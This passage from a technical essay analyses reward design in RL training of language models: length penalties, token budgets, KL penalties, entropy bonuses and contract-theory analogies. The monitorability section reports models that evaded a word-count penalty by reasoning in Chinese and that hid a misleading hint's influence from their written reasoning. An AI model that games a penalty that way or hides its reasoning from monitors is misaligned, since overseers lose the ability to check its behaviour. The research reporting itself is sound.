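In the stopping example, let the penalty per token be 0.0006 times the solve rate, and suppose the policy takes the solve rate as given. The hard task, which got no effort under the flat penalty, now gets about 1,210 tokens and is right 45% of the time. The easy task gets about 450 tokens and is right 89% of the time. A lower flat penalty of λ = 0.00029 does slightly better with the same total of 1,660 tokens. The policy then uses about 570 tokens on the easy task and 1,090 on the hard one, and is right 94% and 42% of the time, for an average of 68.1% compared with 67.4% under the adaptive penalty. The flat penalty does better because it makes the last token equally productive on every task, while a lower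 penalty on hard tasks moves tokens away from easy tasks, where they would have raised accuracy more.

If all right answers are equally valuable and λ is the true cost of a token, the policy should give up on problems where the tokens needed cost more than a right answer is worth. Adaptive penalties therefore need another justification. One is that hard problems may be worth more. Another is that training is meant to lower τ, which the example treats as fixed. A policy that gives up on hard problems early in training produces no right answers to learn from, so it may keep giving up on them permanently. This seems a good reason for low penalties on hard problems during training, but a weaker reason to want long answers to them afterwards.

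An economist would worry that raising the length penalty as the solve rate rises could cause a ratchet effect, in which workers hold back because they know good results lead to tougher targets. The effect should matter less here, because one response barely changes its group's solve rate and ordinary training does not reward a policy for keeping later penalties low.

The original form of GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, which can unintentionally change the strength of the length penalty. When the sampled answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division scales those differences to the same size however small λ is. A tiny flat penalty can therefore push the model strongly towards shorter wrong answers on the hardest problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes subtracting the group's average reward without dividing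 by the spread, which preserves the scale of λ.

### Problems that share a budget

A limit on tokens implies a penalty on each token. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues treat length control as a constraint and use a standard Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty while responses exceed the limit and lowers it while they are below it. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β in much the same way to reach a target divergence.

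A token budget shared between tasks can replace an explicit per-token penalty. If the policy in the example had 1,660 tokens for one easy and one hard task, its best split would be the same as under a flat penalty of 0.00029 per token. With a shared budget, each token used on one task is unavailable for the other. Multitask theory depends on this kind of competition for a worker's attention, and a KL penalty does not create it.

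Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, trained models this way. Each prompt held three mathematics problems, the whole response could have up to 5,120 tokens, and the reward counted only right answers and correct formatting. They then tested the models on single problems, with these results:

| Starting model | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JustRL, 1.5 billion parameters | −40% to −63% | up on three benchmarks, down on two |
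| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | −16% to −32% | up on all five |

Accuracy changed most on the 2025 AIME, where the smaller model lost 6.7 points and the larger gained 13.3. That test has 30 questions, so those changes amount to two and four questions. The token savings are much better established than the accuracy gains.

Yang and colleagues also tried a flat penalty, and training collapsed to truncated answers that were all wrong. They conclude that budgets are fundamentally better than penalties. The collapse resembles the bottom right corner of the stopping table, but the penalty seems too small to explain it. In one version, a full set of right answers earned 5 and a response of the maximum length lost 1, so a policy that was right more than a fifth of the time would have earned more by continuing than by giving up. The more likely cause is how training responded to the penalty. DeepSeek-AI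 trained a far larger model with a per-token penalty and reported no such collapse.

Most of the text the models stopped writing was repeated checking of steps that were already correct, and second and third strategies for problems that the first had solved. On one problem, the smaller model wrote more than 32,000 tokens before training, ending in meaningless characters, and after training it solved the problem in 2,692. Yang and colleagues report that no mathematical steps disappeared in the examples they examined.

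When the reward counts only the final answer, checking earns back part of its length penalty by sometimes catching an error, but explaining the answer to a reader earns nothing, so even a very small penalty is enough to remove the explanation. Suppose π0 adds a 300-token explanation to half of its answers, and λ is 0.0002. Each explanation then lowers the reward by 0.06, and a policy without a KL penalty drops explanations altogether. With a KL penalty at β = 0.05, they remain in 23% of answers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher similarly stops encouraging curiosity and turns to test preparation, however small the bonus.

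Designers can respond by penalizing some tokens more than others. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) counts the words that signal reflection and penalizes them separately, at a rate that depends on the problem's complexity. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) mainly penalizes steps that contribute little to the answer. In its experiments, a penalty on total length shortened responses quickly but left accuracy noticeably lower, while the stepwise penalty shortened them steadily and reached the highest accuracy of the methods compared. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides the penalty according to each chunk's role in the reasoning. These methods protect useful reasoning, but they would protect explanation only if the designer counted it as useful, since it may not help make the answer right.

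### Whether shorter reasoning tells readers less

People and monitoring programs read a model's written reasoning to understand or check its behaviour, so the loss of explanation could matter for safety. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics under three kinds of length pressure: a plain cut-off, Aggarwal and Welleck's exact target, and Moonshot's ranking. They tested the target method at three lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and length setting.

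They measure faithfulness by how much the written reasoning helps other language models predict the model's answers to similar questions. This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In one model, the target method shortened the reasoning by about 70% and cut the score from 38.4% to around 21%. But the ranking method shortened another model's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%, and the cut-off removed 42% of the reasoning in one model and 29% in another without lowering either score.

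Missing information explains only part of the decline in faithfulness. The trained models also answered the same question less consistently across attempts, and no explanation can make a variable answer predictable. Changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). On diabetes records, for example, one model answered yes before training for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the rest. After training, it still described glucose as the main factor but followed it much less reliably, and its faithfulness score on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The reasoning itself also got somewhat worse. When a changed detail in the question changed the model's answer, the reasoning became a worse guide in 10 of the 15 combinations, by 3 to 8 points.

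Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning alone that something improper influenced the answer. When the influence was a user's opinions, the score never fell more than 0.08 below the original model's, even when the reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest responses still opened by summarising the user's views. The other test added a misleading hint to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with a 512-token target lost more than 0.2, and one fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In some cases the models no longer mentioned the hint in their reasoning. In others they presented it as confirming a medical argument rather than as the reason for the answer.

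The size of the drop depended on how much training had compressed a model's reasoning, not on how long the reasoning was afterwards. This fits the idea that moderate pressure removes mostly repetition, while severe pressure also removes reasons. Earlier results that Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite are similarly mixed. In 2025, MacDermott and colleagues found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to evade the count by reasoning in Chinese. In 2026, Kaufmann and colleagues predicted a decline and found one in toy tasks. None of this is direct evidence about human readers, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test agents on long tasks, whose reasoning may matter most for oversight.

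### The KL penalty on long responses

A KL penalty can also act as a length penalty, because it adds up over tokens. If each token departs from π0 by the same amount on average, a response twice as long incurs twice the penalty. At β = 0.05 and 0.004 nats per token, each additional token adds 0.0002 to the penalty, the lowest per-token penalty in the stopping table.

The KL penalty only partly resembles a length penalty. Tokens to which the policy and π0 assign the same probability add nothing to it, however many there are. At the optimum, two responses with equal rewards have equal log ratios whatever their lengths, so the longer one departs less from π0 per token. The KL penalty therefore does not favour short responses as such. It preserves π0's mix of lengths among responses with the same reward, and limits the shift towards longer responses when the reward favours them. *ODIN* found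 that a larger β prevented excessive growth in length but also lowered the policy's win rate.

The original form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging across responses, so a long response has the same total weight as a short one, and a KL term in the loss does not grow with length. The averaging also dilutes punishment, since each token of a wrong answer with 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the weight it would get in one with 1,000. Yu and colleagues blame this for an unhealthy growth in length during their training, because gibberish and repetition in very long responses went largely unpunished. When they gave every token equal weight, length grew more steadily and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by one point.

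## Entropy bonuses: a price on committing to one answer

An entropy bonus adds α to the reward for each nat of the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) traces the technique to 1991 and notes that it clearly helps programs that learn to play games or control robots but does little for language models.

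### Random choice as the free action

The entropy of a policy is

H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y)

The policy's entropy is zero if it always gives the same response, and log N if it gives N responses equally often. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of responses the policy chooses among. For example, an even split between two responses has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and e^0.69 is about 2.

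Let U be the uniform distribution, which gives each response probability 1/N. The KL divergence of π from U is Σ π(y) · log(N · π(y)), which equals log N − H(π), so

α · H(π) = α · log N − α · KL(π, U)

Because the first term is constant, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with U as the reference policy. This penalty is zero when the policy chooses uniformly at random.

With a KL penalty as well, the objective is E[r] − β · KL(π, π0) + α · H(π), or

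Σ π(y) · [ r(y) + β · log π0(y) − (α + β) · log π(y) ]

The argument that gave the KL optimum now gives

π(y) ∝ π0(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp( r(y)/(α+β) )

The bonus lowers the incentive strength from 1/β to 1/(α+β) and also flattens the reference policy. When α equals β, for instance, a response that is 10,000 times rarer than another under π0 counts as only 100 times rarer. For the earlier example, with responses A, B and C and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best policies are these:

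| β | α | A | B | C | Mean reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.83 |

Adding an entropy bonus of 0.5 to a KL coefficient of 0.5 doubles the share of A, the worst response. Raising β to 1 instead weakens the incentive by the same amount but lowers reward more, because C is rare under π0 and the bonus reduces the influence of π0. With three responses to choose from, the bonus looks like the better way to weaken an incentive.

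### From four actions to 100,000 tokens

The effect of an entropy bonus depends on the number of alternatives. Suppose one option earns 1 and the rest earn 0, with α = 0.2 and no KL penalty. With four options, like the moves in a simple game, the best policy picks the good one 98% of the time. With 100,000, like the tokens in a vocabulary, it picks the good one 0.15% of the time. Each of the 99,999 bad options is still 148 times less likely than the good one, but their combined probability is 99.85%.

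For a single choice, lowering α to 0.065 brings the figure back to 98%. Length is the bigger problem, because a response involves many choices but gets one reward at the end. Over 1,000 tokens, a policy that picks every token at random has an entropy of about 11,500 nats. Even at α = 0.001, its bonus is 11.5, while the reward for a right answer is 1. Averaging the bonus over tokens does not help if the training code averages the reward term in the same way.

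Shen proves that, once training has converged, the entropy bonus lowers average reward by at most α · log(N/N*), where α is the bonus's weight, N is the number of possible responses and N* is the number of best ones. This limit is 1.39α for four options with one best, and up to about 11,500α for a 1,000-token response with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal but not when only one was.

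Most of the alternatives in a vocabulary are also useless, and a random token is usually a bigger mistake than a random move in a game with four legal moves. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens available to Qwen2.5-7B typically have a probability above one in a million. They add that a stray token does more damage in a long derivation, since every later step builds on it.

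### A cost of precision

In economics, *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) derives the same formula for a person who must make an effort to carry out a choice accurately. If that effort lowers the person's utility in a particular way, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(utility/c), where the constant c plays the role of α. This is the multinomial logit model, which economists often use to describe consumer demand.

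In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay model a decision maker who does not know what the options are worth and can study them at a cost proportional to the expected fall in the entropy of his beliefs. He chooses by a logit rule weighted towards the options that looked good beforehand, which has the same form as the KL optimum. If all the options looked alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the rule is the plain logit. The weights depend on the cost of information, whereas π0 is fixed in advance.

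Both models penalise the agent for precision, regardless of how much work an option involves. At α = 0.2, the penalty for always choosing the same one of four options is 0.28 larger than for choosing uniformly at random, whether that option takes a minute's work or a day's. An entropy bonus is therefore a poor substitute for a worker's effort cost. When the designer adds it to the reward, it can also work against a length penalty, because each additional uncertain token adds entropy. At α = 0.001, another 1,000 tokens with 0.3 nats of entropy each add 0.3 to the reward.

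The logit model also has a well-known flaw, which the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Adding a duplicate of an option raises the chance that the agent picks one of the pair. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one has nine possible wordings and the other has one. A policy with only an entropy bonus gives the first answer 90% of the time. The decision maker in Matějka and McKay's model ignores duplicates he knows about, but an entropy bonus treats each string of tokens as a separate option, so it may increase variety of wording where the designer wanted variety of ideas.

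### Entropy collapse

Designers of reasoning models became interested in entropy because it disappears so quickly in training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Performance R followed the law

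R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are fitted constants. Performance therefore cannot pass b − a, the level it reaches when entropy runs out. The two percentages fit the law well. If entropy starts at 0.3 nats and ends near zero, a 73% fall should bring 76% of the gain.

More entropy might not have meant better performance. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) derives the law from a policy that simply shifts probability towards its best strategies, as the KL optimum does when β falls. As the policy concentrates, the gap between its average reward and the best available reward shrinks in proportion to exp(H), the effective number of strategies still in use. The exponent can differ, depending on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best. On this account, falling entropy is largely a by-product of learning, and a bonus that keeps entropy high does not improve the best strategy.

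Liu shows that entropy rises at first if the better strategies start out rare. In the three-response example, it is 0.80 under π0, rises to 1.09 at β = 1, and falls to 0.78 at β = 0.5. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary of Cui and colleagues' work in the documentation of a training library, likewise explains that in a single update, rewarding an already common token lowers entropy and rewarding a rare one raises it. In the models Cui and colleagues trained, the rewarded tokens were mostly common already.

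Low entropy can still do harm. Shen proves that the gradient of the reward is at most twice the entropy, so a policy without entropy stops learning, even if it has settled on a bad answer. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the models whose entropy collapses most are also the worst calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

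But entropy is a weak indicator of performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods at two model sizes and finds that accuracy does not follow entropy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) even penalises entropy when training on verified solutions. It cites a 2025 result by Agarwal and colleagues in which minimising entropy on a model's own unlabelled answers improved its performance in mathematics, physics and programming.

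### Why a fixed bonus is hard to set

An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy for collapse, but several groups have found that it fails. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with α = 0.005. By step 40 entropy had exploded, the model's distribution over its first token was nearly uniform across the vocabulary, and its answers were mostly meaningless. At α = 0.001 entropy did not explode, but the bonus had little benefit. In their main comparison, an ordinary bonus raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks only from 44.2% to 44.5%.

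The right coefficient also depends on the data. *Magistral* (2025), a report by Mistral, describes two runs with a 3-billion-parameter model and the same bonus. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the training data was mathematics alone, but rose sharply when it was mathematics and code. In one of Shen's runs, a constant coefficient held entropy steady for about 200 steps, but then entropy fluctuated wildly.

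In theory, the combined objective has a unique optimum for any positive α, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, goes too far in concluding that a global bonus has no equilibrium. Its reason is that a setting that balances at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400, and the pressure opposing the bonus does vary in practice. Under GRPO, for example, nothing opposes the bonus when the sampled answers to a problem are all right or all wrong.

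The bonus's effect can also grow during training. If each token had its own adjustable score, the bonus would raise that score at the rate −α · π · (log π + H), where π is the token's probability. This rate is almost zero for a token with a probability of one in a billion, but it grows as the token becomes more likely, and there are 150,000 such tokens. This may be why a bonus can seem harmless for some time and then dominate training, and why α = 0.001 was safe in a short run even though the optimal policy at that setting could well produce gibberish.

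### Remedies

One remedy is to adjust α during training. Shen raises it when entropy falls below a lower limit and reduces it when entropy exceeds an upper limit, much as Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β. *Scaling Up RL* switches the bonus on and off around a target entropy because tuning a fixed coefficient is "notoriously brittle", but reports that the target also needs careful calibration. Jiang and colleagues replace the bonus with a penalty on the squared distance between current entropy and its level at the start of training, which penalizes a rise in entropy as much as an equal fall.

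Another approach is to give the bonus only for sensible alternatives. Jiang and colleagues compute entropy only at the positions where the model is least certain, and only over the most likely tokens there. These positions tend to hold words such as "Then" that set the direction of the reasoning. Together with the squared penalty, this raised average accuracy to 46.1% and majority-vote accuracy from 48.7% to 54.6%. *PAEC* (2026) objects that ignoring the other positions may throw away useful information.

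Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of unlikely tokens. On AIME 2024, their model scored 57.9% with no bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the whole vocabulary and 58.1% with a bonus over likely tokens only. The test has 30 problems, so the drop with the whole-vocabulary bonus amounts to about one and a half problems, but it fits the theory. The restricted bonus is largest when the model chooses at random among tokens it already rates as likely, rather than among all tokens. That makes it more like a KL penalty, and it seems to remove the harm without improving the score much over no bonus.

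Designers can also change the update instead of the reward. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 times its value at sampling. The upper limit lets a token at 50% gain 10 percentage points in an update but a token at 1% gain only 0.2, so it mainly holds back rare tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* (2025) finds that removing the upper limit raises entropy and removing the lower one reduces it. Yu and colleagues raise the upper limit in DAPO. Mistral also raises it, and found that this preserved entropy on mathematics and avoided the explosion in entropy on the mixed data.

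Cui and colleagues restrict updates on the few tokens that reduce entropy most, in two versions called Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Other groups have since tested both as rivals to their own methods. The average accuracies, in per cent, are comparable only within a row:

| Test | Baseline | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 38.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Cui and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 45.8 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
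| Jiang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 44.2 | 43.0 | 44.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 41.2 | 39.3 | 39.3 |

Researchers have little incentive to tune a competitor's method well, so the lower rows may be unfair. Still, the gains at 7 billion parameters did not carry over, and nobody in these comparisons repeated the larger test. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports one Clip-Cov run whose accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Its answers had grown to the token limit and nearly all of them failed, so most updates contained no information about which answers were better. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that developers have had strong results both with and without entropy bonuses.

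### Exploring and staying varied

Most of these methods use entropy for exploration, to keep the policy trying alternatives until it finds good ones, so the bonus can be temporary. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, C has a probability of 53% while α is 0.5. This returns to 71% once the designer removes the bonus and training reaches the new optimum. A designer who wants the finished model to give varied answers has to keep the bonus and accept its effect on their quality.

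That second aim involves a trade-off even in mathematics. Training on verifiable rewards typically lets a model solve more problems on its first attempt, but the original model solves more when both get many attempts. Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain on the first attempt lowers the chance of solving another problem. In that case, a diversity bonus can improve both measures only if training was reducing variety without improving first-attempt success.

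A designer may want varied answers on matters of taste. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that when people disagree, a model's answers should reflect how opinion is divided. Reward models normally assume that the odds of people preferring one response to another equal the exponential of the difference in reward. The policy that reproduces those odds is proportional to exp(r), which is the optimum when α = 1 and β = 0.

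Suppose 70% of people would rather have a model suggest tea than coffee, and π0 suggests tea 10% of the time:

| Training objective | Share of tea |
|---|---|
| reward alone | 100% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 21% |
| both, α = β = 0.5 | 44% |
| entropy bonus, α = 1 | 70% |

If π0 suggested tea only 1% of the time, the KL penalty would leave it at 2%, even with a perfectly accurate reward. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, and show that other divergences from π0 have the same problem. In their experiments, π0 usually gave one of two sampled responses nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since longer strings are less likely. If so, the comparison overstates the collapse of opinion, because a long answer recommending tea is only one of many ways to recommend it.

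Xiao and colleagues' full entropy bonus had the vocabulary problem. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model chooses between at each step, from about 7 to 2,344. They therefore apply the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under π0, and apply a KL penalty to the rest. This reduced the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 41% for that model and by 29% for Llama-2-7B. The Llama model's average response grew from 108 tokens to 254, which might be expected if longer text earns a larger entropy bonus. They recommend matching preferences only where there is no single right answer.

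Hu and colleagues encourage variety between whole responses. They add a random number from 1 to 10 to half of the training prompts and reward the model for being confident given the number, while keeping a weaker entropy bonus on the ordinary prompts. Different numbers then lead to different lines of reasoning. Average accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 points on three of four models, but by only 0.2 points on the fourth, which was the least able to find valid alternatives.

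### Protection against a wrong reward

An entropy bonus might also help when the proxy reward is wrong. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising the worst-case reward over a certain set of alternative rewards. For a single choice, their result implies that

E[V] ≥ E[r] − α · KL(π, U) − α · log M

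where M is the average of exp((r − V)/α) over all responses, weighted equally. When M is at most 1, true value is at least as high as the reward minus the charge.

In their example, two options have rewards of 2 and 1. At α = 1, the best policy picks the better option 73% of the time, and its average true value is at least 1.62 whenever M is at most 1. Under the same limit, a policy that always picks the better option is guaranteed only 1.31.

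The condition on M is demanding because it requires errors to offset each other. In the worst case for this policy, the true values are both 1.62, so the reward overrates one option and underrates the other. A reward model that overrates some responses and underrates none fails the condition. For example, response C has a reward of 2 and a true value of 0, while the rewards for A and B are accurate. At α = 1, M is 3.1 and the formula guarantees a true value of only 0.17, compared with 0.33 from choosing at random.

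Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set of alternative rewards is unusual and that protection requires a large α. In one of their simulated robot tasks, policies trained with an entropy bonus learned several routes for pushing a puck to its goal, and often avoided an obstacle that was added only after training. When Eysenbach and Levine instead knocked the puck off course, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient handled large disturbances. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any chosen set of alternative rewards, there is a reward whose maximum-entropy policy is robust to that set, but finding that reward requires solving the robust problem first.

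Large coefficients are probably impractical for language models if 0.005 can produce gibberish. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) extends the analysis to KL penalties, where the reference policy π0 replaces the uniform distribution. M is then an average over text that π0 would plausibly produce, so errors on meaningless strings barely affect it. Rare responses with very large errors still affect M, for the same reason that a KL penalty doesn't constrain a policy when rewards are heavy-tailed.

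## Whether a tradeoff between distortion and rent reappears

In contract theory, a principal often accepts less work than would be efficient so that she can leave the agent a smaller rent. This makes sense only if the agent's rent reduces her own payoff, and a policy's reward normally doesn't reduce the designer's.

### An agent who knows his own costs

Laffont and Martimort (2001) explain the tradeoff in *The Theory of Incentives I* with a buyer who orders q units of a good from an agent. Suppose q units are worth 4√q to her, and each unit costs the agent either 1 or 2, with equal probability. An order is efficient when one more unit would be worth what it costs, which happens at 4 units for the low-cost agent and 1 unit for the high-cost agent. A buyer who knew the agent's cost would pay only enough to cover it, which is 4 for the low-cost agent and 2 for the high-cost agent. Her profit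 would also be 4 or 2, an average of 3.

If only the agent knows his cost, these offers fail. A low-cost agent can pose as a high-cost one, deliver a single unit for 2 and keep 1. To get four units from him, the buyer must let him earn at least that much, so she pays 5. The extra 1 is his information rent. It equals the difference in unit costs multiplied by the quantity she orders from a high-cost agent, so she can reduce it by ordering less from him:

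| Offer to the high-cost agent | Rent of the low-cost agent | Average total gains | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.50 |
| 4/9 of a unit for 8/9 | 4/9 | 2.89 | 2.67 |

Cutting the high-cost agent's order slightly below one unit loses the buyer almost nothing, because the last bit of that unit was worth barely more than it cost, but the rent falls in proportion to the cut. The buyer stops cutting when her marginal value reaches 3, which is the cost of 2 plus 1 for the rent that another unit adds. If nine agents in ten had low costs, she would stop at a marginal value of 11 and order only 0.03 units from a high-cost agent. The low-cost agent's order stays at four units in both cases.

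Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, study a regulator who sees a firm's costs but not the firm's initial efficiency or its effort to reduce them. As Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarize it, the regulator trades off efficient production against getting the firm to reveal what it knows, and the best contract makes the firm bear a fixed share of any cost overrun. Suppose an inefficient firm's costs start 0.5 higher than an efficient firm's, and cutting costs by e takes effort worth e²/2 to either. If both firms bear their overruns in full, both cut costs by the efficient amount, 1, but the efficient firm earns a rent of 0.375. If the two kinds are equally likely and the regulator counts every payment as a loss, it does better to make the inefficient firm bear only half of its overruns. That firm then cuts costs by 0.5, and the efficient firm's rent falls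 to 0.125. The distortion here is a weak incentive, so reducing rent is another reason for low-powered pay.

An agent can also earn rent because the principal cannot fine him. Suppose effort costs him 1 and raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%. If the principal can't make him pay for failure, he needs a bonus of 4 for success to make effort worthwhile. His expected pay is then 3 and his rent 2. The principal asks for effort only if success is worth at least 12 more to her than failure, although effort is efficient whenever the difference exceeds 4. Laffont and Martimort describe this as a tradeoff between inducing effort and giving the agent a limited-liability rent.

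### What the tradeoff assumes

The buyer's problem assumes that the agent knows something she doesn't, that he can refuse a bad offer, and that whatever he receives comes out of her profit.

The first premise partly holds in fine-tuning. The designer sets the coefficients β and λ, so she knows the penalty for each nat or token. She may not know how many tokens a prompt will require, though she can usually estimate this by sampling answers.

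This ignorance does little harm, because the third premise fails. Suppose each unit of output carries a penalty of 1 on easy prompts and 2 on hard ones, these penalties match the designer's real costs, and she can't tell the prompts apart. If she sets the reward at 4√q for every prompt, the policy produces four units on easy prompts and one on hard ones, both of which are efficient. A buyer who offered the same terms would pay out the full value of the goods and make no profit. The designer pays no wage, so she has no reason to reduce output on hard prompts to 4/9 of a unit.

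The failure of the second premise would by itself keep the tradeoff from reappearing. If the designer disliked high rewards, she could subtract 4 from all of them. The policy's reward after penalties would then be 0 on easy prompts and −2 on hard ones. A high-cost agent would refuse those terms, but the policy can't refuse and would produce the same quantities as before.

Laffont and Martimort note that a planner who gave equal weight to the principal and the agent would care only about efficiency, since rent just moves money between them. A designer also cares only about efficiency, but her reason is that she can raise the policy's reward without lowering anyone's income.

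The original tradeoff between distortion and rent can still arise when someone pays a company for its model's work, since the company keeps the money. Wang and colleagues distinguish their setup, where the agent is the language model, from earlier work by Saig and colleagues, where the agent is the company providing the service.

### Rewards with a cap

Wang and colleagues restore one restriction from contract theory, a form of limited liability that keeps every reward between 0 and a cap. The designer chooses the rewards, and the policy is the KL optimum for those rewards. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower chooses the best response.

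They prove that the best reward for each prompt gives the full cap to responses whose true value is above a threshold m, and 0 to those below it. The threshold equals the average true value of the responses that the policy ends up giving.

The proof rests on what happens when the designer slightly raises the reward for one response y. The average true value changes at the rate

π(y) · ( V(y) − E[V] ) / β

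This is positive for every response that is better than the current average, and the designer pays no wages, so she keeps raising the response's reward until she reaches the cap. In the debt contract described earlier, the principal stopped sooner because each increase in a wage also cost her π(y).

The earlier example, with responses A, B and C and true values of 0, 1 and 2, shows how the threshold works. At β = 1, the results are these:

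| Cap | Best rewards for A, B, C | Mean true value | Mean with true values rescaled to fit the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 4 | 1.75 | 1.62 |

When the cap is low, B is better than the average the policy can achieve, so it gets the full reward. With a higher cap, the average rises above 1 and B gets no reward. Rewarding only the best response can be a mistake if that response is rare. In an example with five responses, Wang and colleagues find that doing so gives an average utility of 1.06, compared with 1.39 when other good responses also get high rewards.

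In the earlier political example, exaggerating the rewards from 1 and 2 to 0 and 3 raised the user's average utility from 1.23 to 1.69. With only two responses, tripling the gap between the rewards has the same effect as cutting β from 1 to 1/3, so the example shows the benefit of a stronger incentive more than the benefit of a threshold. Wang and colleagues reply to a similar point by noting that the threshold depends on the prompt, so their method in effect sets a different strength for each prompt.

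The exaggerated rewards would make a bad wage contract, because a principal who paid them would spend 2.07 on average to raise the value of the output by 0.59. At β = 1, her best contract pays nothing, and she accepts the base model's behaviour. Contract theory predicts this distortion, which disappears when rewards cost her nothing.

Honest rewards do better in this example if each nat of divergence is a real loss of β. More generally, a multiple of true value gives the best average value for any given divergence. With a cap of 4, the threshold reward in the table gives an average value of 1.75 at a divergence of 1.58 nats. Rewards of 2.5 times the true value give 1.79 at the same divergence, but they need a range of 5, which exceeds the cap. A threshold reward is therefore best only if the designer needs to limit the size of rewards rather than the divergence.

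The cap guarantees only a loose limit on divergence. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most the cap divided by β, multiplied by the number of tokens. For a 128-token response with a cap of 10 and β = 1, that limit is 1,280 nats.

The comparison with limited liability is also incomplete. A floor under wages creates rent because the principal can't take back what she pays, and the rent shrinks if the agent has assets to forfeit. For a policy, only the distance between the reward's floor and its cap matters. Laffont and Martimort derive all-or-nothing pay for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability who chooses between two levels of effort. But their principal saves money by paying only for the single outcome that is the best evidence of effort, whereas Wang and colleagues' designer gives the full reward to everything above average.

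### Tests of the capped reward

In their tests, which steered models without retraining them, Wang and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, because small errors near a sharp threshold can switch the reward from nothing to the maximum. In the version they tested most widely, a reward model scores the ten likeliest next tokens. The average rewards were these:

| Model and prompts | No steering | Original reward | Shaped reward |
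|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, assistant requests | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, Reddit-style questions | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, assistant requests | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, Reddit-style questions | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

Steering with the original reward accounts for most of the improvement, and the new shape adds 0.10 to 0.32. GPT-4 rated the shaped responses at least as good as those from the original reward 67% of the time. That figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50%. The table's scores come from the same reward model used for steering, but the shaped reward also scored 0.06 to 0.31 higher in three tests with a different scorer.

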